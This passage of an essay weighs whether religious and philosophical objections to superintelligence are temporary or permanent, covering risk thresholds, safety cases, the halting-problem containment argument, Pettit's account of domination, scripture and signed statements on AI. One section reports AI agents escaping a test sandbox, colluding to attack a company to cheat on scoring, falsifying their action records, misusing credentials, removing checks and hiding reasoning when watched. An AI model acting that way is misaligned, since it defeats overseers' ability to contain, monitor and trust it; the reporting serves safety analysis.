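If only human extinction counts as an infinite loss, the argument justifies never building superintelligence only if not building it carries no risk of extinction. If there is any chance that humanity will die out anyway, in a nuclear war or a pandemic, then building and not building both have an infinitely bad expected value, and the sensible course is to choose whichever makes extinction less likely. Someone who became convinced that superintelligence would lower the total risk would then have to support it.

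The same point matters when the loss is finite. Suppose there is a 1% chance of the same catastrophe even if nobody builds superintelligence. With a loss 999 times the benefit, the threshold for p, now the total chance of catastrophe if somebody does build it, rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. A developer who expects a reckless rival to build it first may therefore accept risks that somebody who expects a peaceful life without superintelligence would find unacceptable, and much of their disagreement is about what happens if the developer stops.

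The objector could reply that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one. Many people and most religious traditions agree. But anyone who says this is judging what kind of act it is to cause a catastrophe, as well as adding up the results.

### What three thousand trials would show

Suppose we accept the figure of 0.1%. The obvious way to show that a system fails less often is to run it many times and count the failures. If a system fails once in a thousand uses on average, its chance of getting through n uses without a failure is 0.999 to the power n, which drops to 5% when n reaches 2,995. So about 3,000 independent trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in all for the same confidence.

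Running a long series of trials is a reasonable way to test a light switch, but it makes no sense for a system whose failure would be irreversible. If each trial carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the series would have a 95% chance of causing the catastrophe it was meant to rule out. Even if the system were ten times safer, the chance of disaster before the testers finished would be about one in four.

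Developers therefore have to use trials in which failure is harmless. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal programming tasks with its GPT-6 Astra model, 18 times the number of trials in the example, and recorded about half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour as with the previous model. But an ordinary programming task gives a system little opportunity to do anything catastrophic, so a good record on such tasks is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had the opportunity.

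The trials also have to be independent, and trials on copies of one model are not, because the copies share the same flaws. If a model behaves well only until it has real power, its copies might pass all 3,000 tests and then all fail at once.

Engineers cannot run 3,000 nuclear power stations to see whether any melt down, so they test the parts, study the design and use the results to argue that the whole station is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how to do this for the most advanced AI. It defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An objector could much more fairly demand a good safety case than 3,000 harmless superintelligences. But a safety case is only as good as the engineers' understanding of what they have built, and "acceptably" leaves open how much risk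 is acceptable, which is a moral question.

### Safety evidence in late 2026

Nobody has come close to making such a case for superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that alignment remained an open scientific problem. They also found that testing a model before release had become harder, because models could increasingly tell a test from real use and find loopholes in the test. Bengio told an interviewer that AI was still advancing much faster than people were learning to manage its risks (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

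They judged, however, that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) lost track of long tasks and coped badly with unexpected obstacles. That reason stopped holding about five months later, in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had set up a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack that lasted days. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

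Two of the findings raise especially serious problems for measuring safety by counting trials. First, the agents' failures were not independent. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Second, the agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions and succeeded in small ways in roughly 7% of the records the investigators examined, so testers cannot assume that such records are accurate.

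The investigation had limits. Three people carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI planned to prevent a repeat. The incident shows that a leading developer could not keep its agents inside a test. It does not show that catastrophe is likely, since nobody died and the attack petered out as the agents' runs ended. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) states more generally that, with current systems, laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their testing environments.

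By December OpenAI was evaluating its models with fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that stood in their way and inventing records.

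Infobae also describes a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The models often guessed what the test was for. They passed 61% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was checking whether they could resist malicious instructions. The researchers caution that six models is a small sample and that the test and the real work matched only approximately. But if they are right, a test score can depend heavily on what the model thinks the tester wants, and can make the model look better or worse than it is in real work.

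Researchers also read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but this is becoming less reliable too. Financial Express reports that Astra is much better than earlier models at changing its visible reasoning when told to, and that it sometimes wrote down much less of its reasoning when it knew someone was watching. So Astra produced fewer serious warnings but is also harder to monitor. An objector could find this worrying without thinking that Astra is hiding anything, because fewer warnings are less reassuring when researchers can see less of the reasoning.

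Outsiders have only recently begun to check developers' own tests up close. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes an agreement for its staff to spend six weeks inside OpenAI assessing how well the company's tests detect deception and manipulation.

A bishop or an imam cannot evaluate most of this personally. Brian Patrick Green, a member of a Vatican working group on AI ethics, suggests trusting the people closest to the technology. He was supporting the many insiders who have called for a slower pace (quoted in Christian 2026, *Experts*). If the same people announced that superintelligence was safe, Green could reasonably be more cautious, because developers stand to make a great deal of money by reassuring the public and usually lose by warning it. But he should still give their judgement some weight if they had looked carefully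 and stopped worrying, since he relies on that judgement when they are worried.

### Whether control is impossible in principle

Jones goes further than the evangelical leaders he quotes, writing that superhuman autonomous systems would be "by nature, uncontrollable". If he is right, there will never be evidence that such a system will stay under control, so people who oppose building one until they see that evidence would have to oppose it permanently.

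Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to prove something like this mathematically in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They began with Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which is the problem of telling whether a computer program will finish or run for ever. Turing showed that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can solve it for every program and every input.

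The proof starts by assuming we have a perfect harm checker, which can determine whether running any given program would harm people. We could then take any program and add an instruction at the end to harm people. The new program does harm only if the original one finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the last instruction. Checking the new program for harm would therefore show us whether the original one finishes. We could do this with every program, which Turing showed to be impossible, so there is no perfect harm checker.

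In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. We could write a program that goes through the even numbers and releases a poison if it finds an exception. To know whether the program is dangerous, the checker would have to know whether Goldbach was right.

The paper also assumes that a superintelligence could run any program and might meet any input, since it would take in the state of the whole world. It concludes that nobody could compute how to contain it.

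The proof shows that no checker works for every program, but we can still prove things about some programs. We can tell that a program that prints today's date and stops is harmless without solving the halting problem. Engineers have also proved that much more complicated programs behave as their specifications require, including seL4, the core of a working operating system. So the designers of a superintelligence would need a proof about their own machine rather than a method that works for every possible one.

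Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that such proofs are possible for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but think a superintelligence could not be restricted enough. They argue that it would be written in a language that can express any program, and would use powerful sensors to deal with problems as open-ended as poverty and epidemics. The point about language is weak, because seL4 is written mostly in C, a general-purpose language in which people also write unpredictable programs. The point about open-ended problems is much stronger, because it is far harder to prove how a machine will behave in the world than how a program will schedule trains. But this is only a reason to expect a proof to be difficult, and their argument depends on its being impossible.

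Their definition of containment is also stricter than someone who fears catastrophe would require. A machine counts as containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A guard that blocked everything it could not prove harmless would fail this definition, because it would sometimes block a harmless action. Nobody would die as a result, but we would lose some of the machine's usefulness. In the earlier formula, the guard lowers both p and B, and a smaller benefit justifies less risk.

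A proof of safety is still out of reach. Nobody knows how to write "does not harm people" as a mathematical specification, and today's systems consist largely of billions of numbers that a training process adjusted and no engineer chose. An objector can cite these problems as reasons to wait, perhaps for a very long time, but the theorem does not justify a permanent objection.

### Endangering people as a wrong in itself

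Suppose a man has a revolver with a thousand chambers, one of them loaded. He spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping neighbour, and pulls the trigger for fun. It doesn't fire, and she never finds out.

Nothing bad has happened to her, but nearly everyone will think he has wronged her. His fun was worth less than her risk, but that isn't all that was wrong with what he did. Suppose a billionaire had promised to pay for a thousand life-saving operations if the man pulled the trigger. The expected value would be excellent, but many of us would still say he had no right to point the gun at her. If we are right, it can be wrong in itself to expose someone to a grave risk without their consent. Deuteronomy's rule about parapets fits this view, since the owner of an unguarded roof breaks the rule even if nobody falls.

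Jones makes this kind of complaint when he writes that the heads of AI companies are "accepting all these risks on our behalf". His readers did not agree to be at risk, and he could object to that even if he expected everything to turn out well.

This objection does not fit neatly on either side of Comstock's distinction. It is intrinsic because it condemns the act for the kind of act it is, but whether an act is of that kind depends on how likely the harm is. If the revolver had a hundred billion chambers, the man would be putting his neighbour in less danger than a delivery driver does by passing her house. Safety evidence could therefore answer this objection, even though it is intrinsic.

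It also shows that we have to be careful when we ask whether someone would still object to a superintelligence that harmed nobody. A person who objects to recklessness would still object if the machine harmed nobody by luck, but not if its builders had good reason beforehand to know that it would be harmless. A company that built superintelligence without knowing whether it was safe could not defend itself by pointing out that we were all still alive, just as the man with the revolver cannot defend himself by pointing out that it did not fire.

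The usual difficulty with this view is that we put one another at risk all the time. Drivers do not ask pedestrians for permission, and airlines do not ask the people they fly over. If it were always wrong to impose a risk without consent, many ordinary activities would be wrong. A sensible objector to superintelligence will say that these risks are small, that most people who bear them also benefit from cars and aeroplanes, and that the law limits them in ways that voters can change. Superintelligence might also benefit most of the people it puts at risk, but on the evidence available in late 2026, nobody can show that the risk is small. A chance of killing everyone can be grave without being large, even though there is no sharp line between grave risks and ordinary ones.

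If the objection is that people have not consented to superintelligence, we also need to know whose consent would be enough. Eight billion people will never agree unanimously, and babies and future generations cannot agree at all, so requiring everyone's consent would rule out superintelligence permanently. If a fair public decision is enough, the objection lasts only until the public decides in favor. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence takes this second view, since it asks for strong public support.

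Many religious people would not think public support was enough to justify the risk, however fair the vote. If two friends agree to play Russian roulette, neither deceives or forces the other, but Jewish, Christian and Muslim teachers would condemn them both because their lives are not theirs to stake. The same teachers allow a firefighter to enter a burning house and a patient to have a dangerous operation. They judge a risk by the reason for taking it and by whether there is a safer way, and consent alone does not settle either question. To satisfy them, a developer would have to show that the danger was small, or that something terrible would happen without superintelligence and nothing safer would prevent it.

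## The case from domination, which a safe system may not answer

If engineers proved to everyone's satisfaction that a superintelligence would never kill or injure anybody, people who objected only because they feared a catastrophe would no longer have a reason to. But some religious critics would still refuse to live under the machine's power, or under the power of its owners.

Pope Leo is mainly worried about AI's owners. In *Magnifica Humanitas* he observes that private companies, many of them multinational, now control most AI and have more resources than many governments. He writes that "we cannot allow a handful of actors to dictate" how the world runs its digital platforms, data and algorithms.

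Pope Leo also wants the world to "disarm" AI. Levin, in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, takes this to mean that countries and companies should stop treating AI as an arms race, as well as renounce war. When Leo presented the encyclical, he warned against developing AI in ways that lead to "domination, exclusion, and death", and said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone. The comparison suggests that he does not want to abolish AI, since a country can give up its nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations. Superintelligence may be much harder to disarm, because a system that designs medicines could also design weapons. Levin points out that the encyclical never explicitly mentions AGI, so readers have to work out for themselves how Leo's idea applies to more powerful systems.

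Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan monk who advises the Vatican on AI, worries more about the machine itself. He writes in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that AI must remain a tool and never become a master, and he fears people will unintentionally set up a "new, lifeless authority."

Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. If the owners keep tight control of a superintelligence, the machine will not rule anybody, but the owners might. If they build it to refuse their improper orders, they will have less power over everyone else, but the machine may also be harder to stop.

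### The slave of a kind master

A slave with a kind master might live where she likes, marry whom she likes and never be given an order. Most of us would still say that she is not free. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks she is unfree because she can do as she likes only while her master lets her. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he traces the idea to the Romans, who contrasted the slave, dependent on a master's will, with the free person, who could make a normal range of choices whatever anyone else wished. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

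For Pettit, one agent dominates another if it can interfere, more or less at will, in the other's choices. It might interfere by removing an option, penalising it, lying about it, or threatening to do any of these. A boss who could sack an employee for her political opinions dominates her, even if he would never do it. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the choices people need to live well in their society, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. The law protects people well enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

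Pettit distinguishes having power over someone from being likely to use it. If your neighbour could have you arrested whenever he liked, evidence of his good character would make your arrest less likely, but you would still be in his power. Similarly, evidence that a superintelligence was kindly would make harm less likely, but people would still be in its power. Someone who might acquire such power one day does not dominate you yet. A company that plans to build a superintelligence gives people something to fear, but domination would begin only when the company or the machine had the power.

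If Pettit is right, the wrong of domination lies in the relationship between the two parties. Domination usually has bad effects too, because people in someone's power flatter him and plan their lives around his moods. A person who weighs consequences can count these effects against superintelligence. But the slave's complaint does not depend on them, and she would still have it even if she had never noticed that anyone owned her.

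*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's account to superintelligence. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about this have tried to work out how to make the computers friendly. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets, and that we should reconsider the research itself.

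The philosopher Niko Kolodny does not accept Pettit's account, and thinks we should mainly object to being another person's inferior. In his reply, Pettit illustrates their disagreement with Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. As Pettit reads Kolodny, Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her and regretted the power that the law gave him, but Pettit thinks the law should take that power away.

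Kolodny also holds that only a human being can be another human being's superior in the relevant sense. If so, people could not be inferior to a superintelligence, though they could still be inferior to its owners. Leo's worry therefore makes sense on both Kolodny's account and Pettit's, but Benanti's needs Pettit's account or a religious argument.

Pettit's account of domination allows for a master that is not alive. He defines an agent as any system that reliably pursues a goal as circumstances change, guided by its representation of the world, and he does not mention consciousness in this definition. But he adds that an agent can dominate only if it is aware of its power. A machine could meet this condition too if an accurate internal record of what it can do is enough for awareness.

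### Why a believer might accept no master but God

In the first book of Samuel, the elders of Israel ask the prophet Samuel for a king like those of other nations, because he is old and his sons take bribes. God tells Samuel that the people have rejected God as their king. Samuel warns them that a king will conscript their sons, take their best fields and make the people his slaves. They insist, because they want someone to lead them and fight their battles.

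A preacher could easily apply this to superintelligence. Human governments are corrupt and slow, and frightened people might beg a machine to take over. In *Israel's Demand for a King*, the Institute for Faith, Work & Economics sees a desire for security and show in the Israelites' request.

The story contains two objections. Samuel objects to what kings do, and his objection would not apply to a machine that took nobody's sons or fields. God's objection would apply even to a good king, because the king would be taking God's place.

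But God then tells Samuel to give the people what they want, and later blesses the monarchy. A scholar quoted in the Naked Bible Podcast's *1 Samuel 8-10, Part 1* (2022) suggests that the king was a "second-best concession". Commentators also disagree about what the king was supposed to replace. In *A King Like The Nations*, Walton (2015) argues that it was the Ark of the Covenant, the sacred chest that had failed to bring victory in an earlier battle. He thinks the people hoped a king could manipulate God into leading their army. If he is right, they were trying to control God, which is different from submitting to a human master.

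So the chapter is weak evidence that God forbids every human ruler, and Deuteronomy explicitly allows Israel to have a king, provided he is an Israelite, does not pile up silver and gold, and reads the law every day so that he does not think himself better than his brothers. Together, the passages support the narrower claim that no ruler may have the unlimited authority that belongs to God.

In the first chapter of Genesis, God gives human beings dominion over the fish, the birds and the other animals. Augustine noticed that this list doesn't include people, and concluded that God had not meant rational creatures made in his image to rule over one another, though he still accepted slavery as a punishment for sin. A modern reader could also use the passage to argue against a machine ruler. People make machines out of the earth that God gave them to look after, so a machine that ruled people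 would reverse the order in Genesis. But a farmer who lets a computer water his crops keeps his dominion as long as he can switch the computer off.

In Leviticus, God forbids selling Israelites into slavery because they are already God's servants. The same chapter lets Israelites buy foreigners as slaves, so anyone who wants a rule for all humanity has to extend the reasoning. The Qur'an has a more general version, in which Muslims invite Jews and Christians to agree that none of them will take others as lords besides God.

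These texts help with a problem for religious people who like Sparrow's argument. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that the argument works equally well against God. Nobody can overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal, and we have no control over what God does to us, however good God is. If we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate us, we should not want God to exist either. Anyone who wants God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises.

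A Jew, Christian or Muslim can reject the premise that we should not want anything to dominate us, and say instead that we should not want any *creature* to dominate us. On this view, God has authority over people because God made them, and a machine cannot acquire the same authority by being clever and good. Similarly, a stranger may be wiser and kinder than a child's parents but has no right to take the child home.

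A believer who gives this reply can no longer say that being in another's power is always wrong, and an atheist has no reason to accept an exception for God. Sparrow can put his argument to anybody who values freedom, but the religious version will persuade only people who already think they owe God this kind of submission.

### Three harmless systems

We can see what remains of the objection to a safe system by imagining three superintelligences that engineers have proved will never injure anyone. One belongs to a single company, another governs people kindly and cannot be removed, and the third is accountable to the public, which can shut it down.

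A company could run an AI system that does exactly what the company tells it, charge fair prices for it and offer it to every country. The system would be a complete success in the usual sense, because it is harmless and under human control. But if a country's banks, schools and courts all came to rely on it, the company could get a law changed just by hinting that it might withdraw the system. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already gives technology executives power over domestic politics, including elections, and that states cannot hold them to account because the companies are multinational and innovate quickly.

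The pope's fear applies fully here. Evidence that the system is safe would not reduce it and might well increase it, because a company has more power over other people if its machine never disobeys. The remedies are political. A government could take over the system, ensure that customers had rival suppliers, or legally bar the company from cutting anyone off. None of these would require people to give up superintelligence, so this objection supports only a delay. If the system only wrote film scripts, even these remedies might be unnecessary, since the company would have little power over anyone's basic choices.

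The kindly governor has ended war and most diseases. It asks people what they want and usually gives it to them, but nobody can remove it. Some people would be delighted with this. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that we want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, agrees with Sparrow that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

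There is a good reply to Rost and Sparrow. Perhaps the real reason we pity a kind master's slave is that her master could change his mind, go bankrupt, or die and leave her to a cruel son. No slave ever had proof that her master would stay kind, so our pity may not carry over to people who have such proof about their governor.

Suppose a healthy woman of forty has a father who holds a court order that lets him veto her job, her marriage and anything she buys, and she is certain that he will never use it. Most people in her position would still want the court to cancel the order, which suggests Pettit is right that the power matters apart from the risk of its use. But she may mainly resent the insult of having another adult as her guardian, as Kolodny would expect, and it is less clear that a machine could insult her in this way.

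Sparrow concedes that human freedom would survive if the system *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could build such a system, and he wonders whether it would really be an agent. Luck answers the question about agency by pointing out that someone incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun is still an agent.

Proof that the governor is unable to turn against us, not merely unwilling, might satisfy Sparrow. It would not satisfy Pettit, who would ask who decides what people's interests are. A governor with a fixed idea of those interests might keep acting on it after people had changed their minds, and they would have no way to correct it.

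A safe system would not satisfy a believer who thinks that people owe unlimited submission only to God. If nobody could remove the system, people would have irreversibly given up the role that Genesis assigns them, and nothing they later learned about its character could change that. This objection rules out such a system permanently, though it may have exceptions. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pets, and some believers might say the same if the only alternative were extinction.

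The publicly governed system works under laws that voters can change. Courts hear complaints about it, and parliament can switch it off. This is close to how Pettit thinks a state can govern people without dominating them. He says a state must let its citizens leave, treat like cases alike, and make its laws under the control of voters and courts. By what he also calls the tough-luck test, if the state decides to build a prison near your house, you should have good reason to think you were just unlucky and the decision did not depend on the authorities' ill will.

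If the public system passed these tests, the objection would be much weaker, but people might have less control in practice than the law gave them. Rost argues that using an override must not require abilities that the overriding body lacks. A parliament that could not follow the system's reasoning might not know when to switch it off. And if the country's food and electricity depended on the system, parliament might be unable to switch it off without hurting voters. Rost also warns that separate checks, such as accountability and the power to shut a system down, would start to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to oversee the system.

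It also matters which public is in charge. A system that answers to American voters could still dominate Kenyans, who have no vote in American elections. Even within one country, a majority might use the system against a minority. Kolodny, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Simpson, objects to Pettit that a people strong enough to control the state would be strong enough to dominate every individual citizen. Pettit answers that the people are not the sort of group that can make plans for whatever situation arises. He compares such a group to a team of lifeguards, who have a ready plan for each of a few emergencies. This is a reasonable answer for an ordinary electorate, but a superintelligence could do the planning for them. A majority that disliked a small religious sect could use the system to act against it, so the constitution would have to limit what even voters could ask of the system.

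Some believers would have a further reservation, because the elders of Israel asked for their king freely and God still took the request as a rejection of him. A vote would not make it right to treat a machine's word as final. But people who used the public system and still made their own decisions would not be giving it the final word, and they would be keeping it under law, as Deuteronomy requires of a king.

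### Who holds the control

A developer could reply that the argument from domination confuses tools with masters, because a system that people can control is a tool, and nobody is a slave to a tool.

This is true of the machine but not of the people who use it. A whip is also a tool, and slaves had good reason to object to the person holding it. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that what we call humanity's power over nature is really power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. When a developer promises that a system will stay under human control, we need to ask which humans will control it and whether anyone else could take that control away. The company's directors control the first of the three systems, and nobody outside the company can remove them. Benanti seems to see this point, since he asks for clear public consent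 as well as agreement among scientists that people can control the system.

Sparrow doubts that a superintelligence would remain a tool. The final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that a superintelligence could outwit any attempt to limit its power. If engineers showed that people could always stop the system, Sparrow would have to withdraw this doubt, but the question of who those people were would remain.

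The developer might also point out that believers regularly accept guidance from people who know more than they do. They take the medicine a doctor prescribes, and many follow a rabbi or a pope. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Rost discusses, held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, as long as they can judge its record. A superintelligence with an excellent record in choosing medicines might qualify.

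Rost replies that Raz's account applies only where people can still judge the record for themselves, which may become very difficult. He also cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that someone should be the boss because they are the expert. A patient can ignore her doctor's advice or find another doctor. If the doctor could force the treatment on her, she would be in his power even if he were right about it.

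Religious authority is a harder case, since ordinary Catholics cannot vote the pope out. They can now leave, and he cannot stop them, but for centuries Christian rulers punished heretics, sometimes with death. A critic could fairly say that the churches were slow to recognize the evils of domination. A Catholic can also argue that the pope's authority comes from God and that he may not change what God has revealed, whereas a machine's authority would come from whoever built it or put it in charge.

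Islamic tradition distinguishes guidance from submission. According to a hadith, a former Christian called Adi ibn Hatim protested to Muhammad that Christians had never worshipped their priests. Muhammad answered that they had worshipped them by letting them decide what was lawful and what was forbidden. A Muslim can ask a superintelligence about the dose of a drug without worshipping it, but if he lets it decide for him what is right and wrong, he has taken it as a lord. If a company can alter its answers, he has taken the company as a lord too.

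## What religious bodies have said, and on what grounds

Some churches published statements on AI well before superintelligence became a political issue. In 2019 the ethics commission of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, released a statement of principles signed by over 70 faith leaders. Waggoner (2026) calls it the first statement on AI ethics from any faith group. In 2023 delegates to the Convention's annual meeting overwhelmingly approved a resolution on AI, which apparently made Southern Baptists the first denomination to take an official position, according to The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023). Both writers have a stake in these claims, since Waggoner works for the Convention's publishing house and the Christian Post writer used to run its ethics commission.

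The Vatican mentioned superintelligence by name in January 2025, in a document from the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith. *Antiqua et Nova* explains that many researchers hope to build AGI, and that some think AGI could one day become superintelligent. The Dicastery does not say in that passage whether anyone should try to build superintelligence.

In May 2025, evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump opposing smarter-than-human machines "that nobody knows how to control", an objection based on the present state of knowledge. In October 2025, religious leaders were able to sign a more carefully worded text.

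### "Not lifted before"

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also strong buy-in from the public. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti.

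The words "not lifted before" mean that the prohibition must stay in place until scientists agree and the public supports building superintelligence, but not that it must end then. Someone who believes that God has forbidden superintelligence forever can therefore sign the statement sincerely, just as a pacifist who opposes all war could sign a petition demanding that her country not go to war before parliament has voted.

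The signature might still mislead people. Someone who wants a permanent ban can truthfully say that it should not be lifted before certain conditions are met, but listeners will expect it to be lifted afterwards. Many readers took the proposed ban to be temporary. Zvi titled his piece *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the proposal a moratorium. Hardin quotes Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Hardin's own summary replaces "not lifted before" with "until".

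So the campaigners seem to have meant "not yet", in words that people who mean "never" can also accept. This helps build a coalition, but it means nobody can tell from a signature alone what the signatory would do if scientists announced that they had solved the control problem.

The requirement of public buy-in matters especially to intrinsic objectors. Suppose scientists agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep control of it. If the statement required nothing more, a person who thinks that only God may create minds could no longer appeal to its conditions. Because the statement also requires public buy-in, she can refuse her support without pointing to any danger. If enough people refuse, for whatever reasons, the prohibition stays.

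This protects her objection only while it is popular. If nine in ten people wanted superintelligence, both conditions might be met, and her objection would have made no difference. She could still argue for keeping the prohibition, since the signatories never promised to lift it. They also don't say how large a majority counts as strong, or in which countries.

Comstock thought nobody should get a technology banned for purely sectarian reasons, so he might have worried that the statement could let a devout majority keep superintelligence illegal because of its theology alone. A defender of the statement could reply that voters in a democracy do not usually have to give their reasons, and that a company needs more permission to do something that may change everyone's life than a farmer needs to plant a new kind of maize. That seems right if the company would be imposing a grave risk or taking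 power over people. If scientists had shown that it would do neither, Comstock's worry would be much harder to dismiss.

### Three religious signatories

Moore told the Future of Life Institute that the country should develop AI tools that cure diseases, and repeated the line about machines that nobody knows how to control. He called creating superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary".

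Moore's use of "unnecessary" is some evidence of what he means by "immoral". People who condemn torture in all circumstances don't usually add that it is unnecessary, because they would condemn it even if it were necessary. If Moore thinks the need for superintelligence is relevant, he may be treating it as a wrong that a great enough need could outweigh. But he may only be answering developers who say they need superintelligence to cure diseases, and he could reject that excuse as false without granting that it would be a good one if it were true.

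In either case, "unnecessary" is a factual claim about what narrower AI tools can do. If such tools failed for thirty years to cure a disease, and strong evidence showed that a superintelligence would succeed, Moore would have to drop this part of his case. He could still object that superintelligence is dangerous, and object on whatever other grounds he has for calling it "immoral". The historian Yuval Noah Harari, another signatory, also calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and he gives no religious reason.

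Kim's objection is milder. He says that "if we race to build superintelligence without clear and morally informed parameters", we may undermine AI's great potential to relieve suffering. He adds that we should not rush to build machines we cannot control. A developer who went slowly, kept control and accepted the right parameters would meet every objection in this passage. But because the parameters must be morally informed, engineers could not set them alone. If they included a rule against creating persons to be used, for example, proof that people could control the machine would not satisfy Kim.

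In his article on superintelligence, Benanti writes that wisdom and moral reasoning are qualities of the soul, and that confusing them with data processing is a grave spiritual error. An algorithm, he says, "cannot possess the breath of life". He also demands a "broad, verified scientific consensus" that people can build advanced AI safely and controllably, along with clear public consent.

One Franciscan starts his argument from the soul, and his beliefs about it help to explain what he thinks a machine must never become or do. He thinks it must never be a master, hold rights or decide to kill someone, and he does not offer to relax any of these limits if safety tests go well. No experiment could tell him whether a machine had a soul, but he consults scientists and the public on a different question, which is whether developers may go ahead and build.

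His wording supports this interpretation. He says that AI systems must "never" make lethal decisions, but only that the development of superintelligence "cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight". In Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*, Jones reports that Benanti has made it clear "that we must not proceed in building superintelligence". This is accurate for now, because the consensus Benanti asks for does not exist, but it leaves out his conditions.

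Benanti also wants people to have a fundamental right to live free of AI. That would help a believer who had lost the public argument, just as conscientious objectors can refuse to fight in a war their country has voted for. It would help her much less if she objected to living in a world run by a superintelligence, since she could not opt out of that on her own.

### "Until", "can" and the rules without conditions

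In March 2026 a coalition of conservatives, progressives and civil society groups published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it. It is not a religious document, but the signatories list faith among the parts of human life that they think AI threatens. They want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably".

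This sounds like the statement of October 2025, but two small words are different. The first is "until". If a father tells his daughter that she can't go out until she has done her homework, he hasn't strictly promised to let her go afterwards, but nearly everyone would hear a promise. Someone who believes superintelligence should never be built would therefore find it harder to sign the declaration in good conscience.

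The other difference is that the declaration uses "can" where the earlier statement uses "will". Scientists might agree that a careful laboratory can build superintelligence safely but expect that careless rivals will not. That would meet the declaration's scientific condition but not the statement's. Someone who fears catastrophe should much prefer "will", because a safe method only helps if developers use it.

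Elsewhere in the declaration, the signatories set rules that have no end condition. They say that nobody should design AI systems that deserve personhood, can resist shutdown, or can improve themselves autonomously. They also say that AI development must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". Two of these rules resemble religious objections, though the signatories give no religious grounds for them. The rule about personhood would satisfy a critic who thinks it wrong to create a person to be used. The rule about agency would exclude a machine governor that nobody could remove, even a benevolent one.

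These rules could make a temporary objection permanent. If any superintelligence would deserve personhood, the coalition would have to oppose building one even after the scientists and the public had approved. But the rule about personhood would not forbid a superintelligence that was merely a tool, as Benanti thinks all machines are.

### The encyclical and its critics

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII confronted industrial capitalism. The date suits the new encyclical, which treats AI mostly as a question of work, justice and power.

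He does not think AI is evil in itself, though he denies that it is neutral, since its makers build their values into it. He recommends prudence, rigorous evaluation and "even, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI". He also wants an international framework to curb the technological arms race. He never uses the word superintelligence, though he warns about Babel and says that human beings must never be "surpassed".

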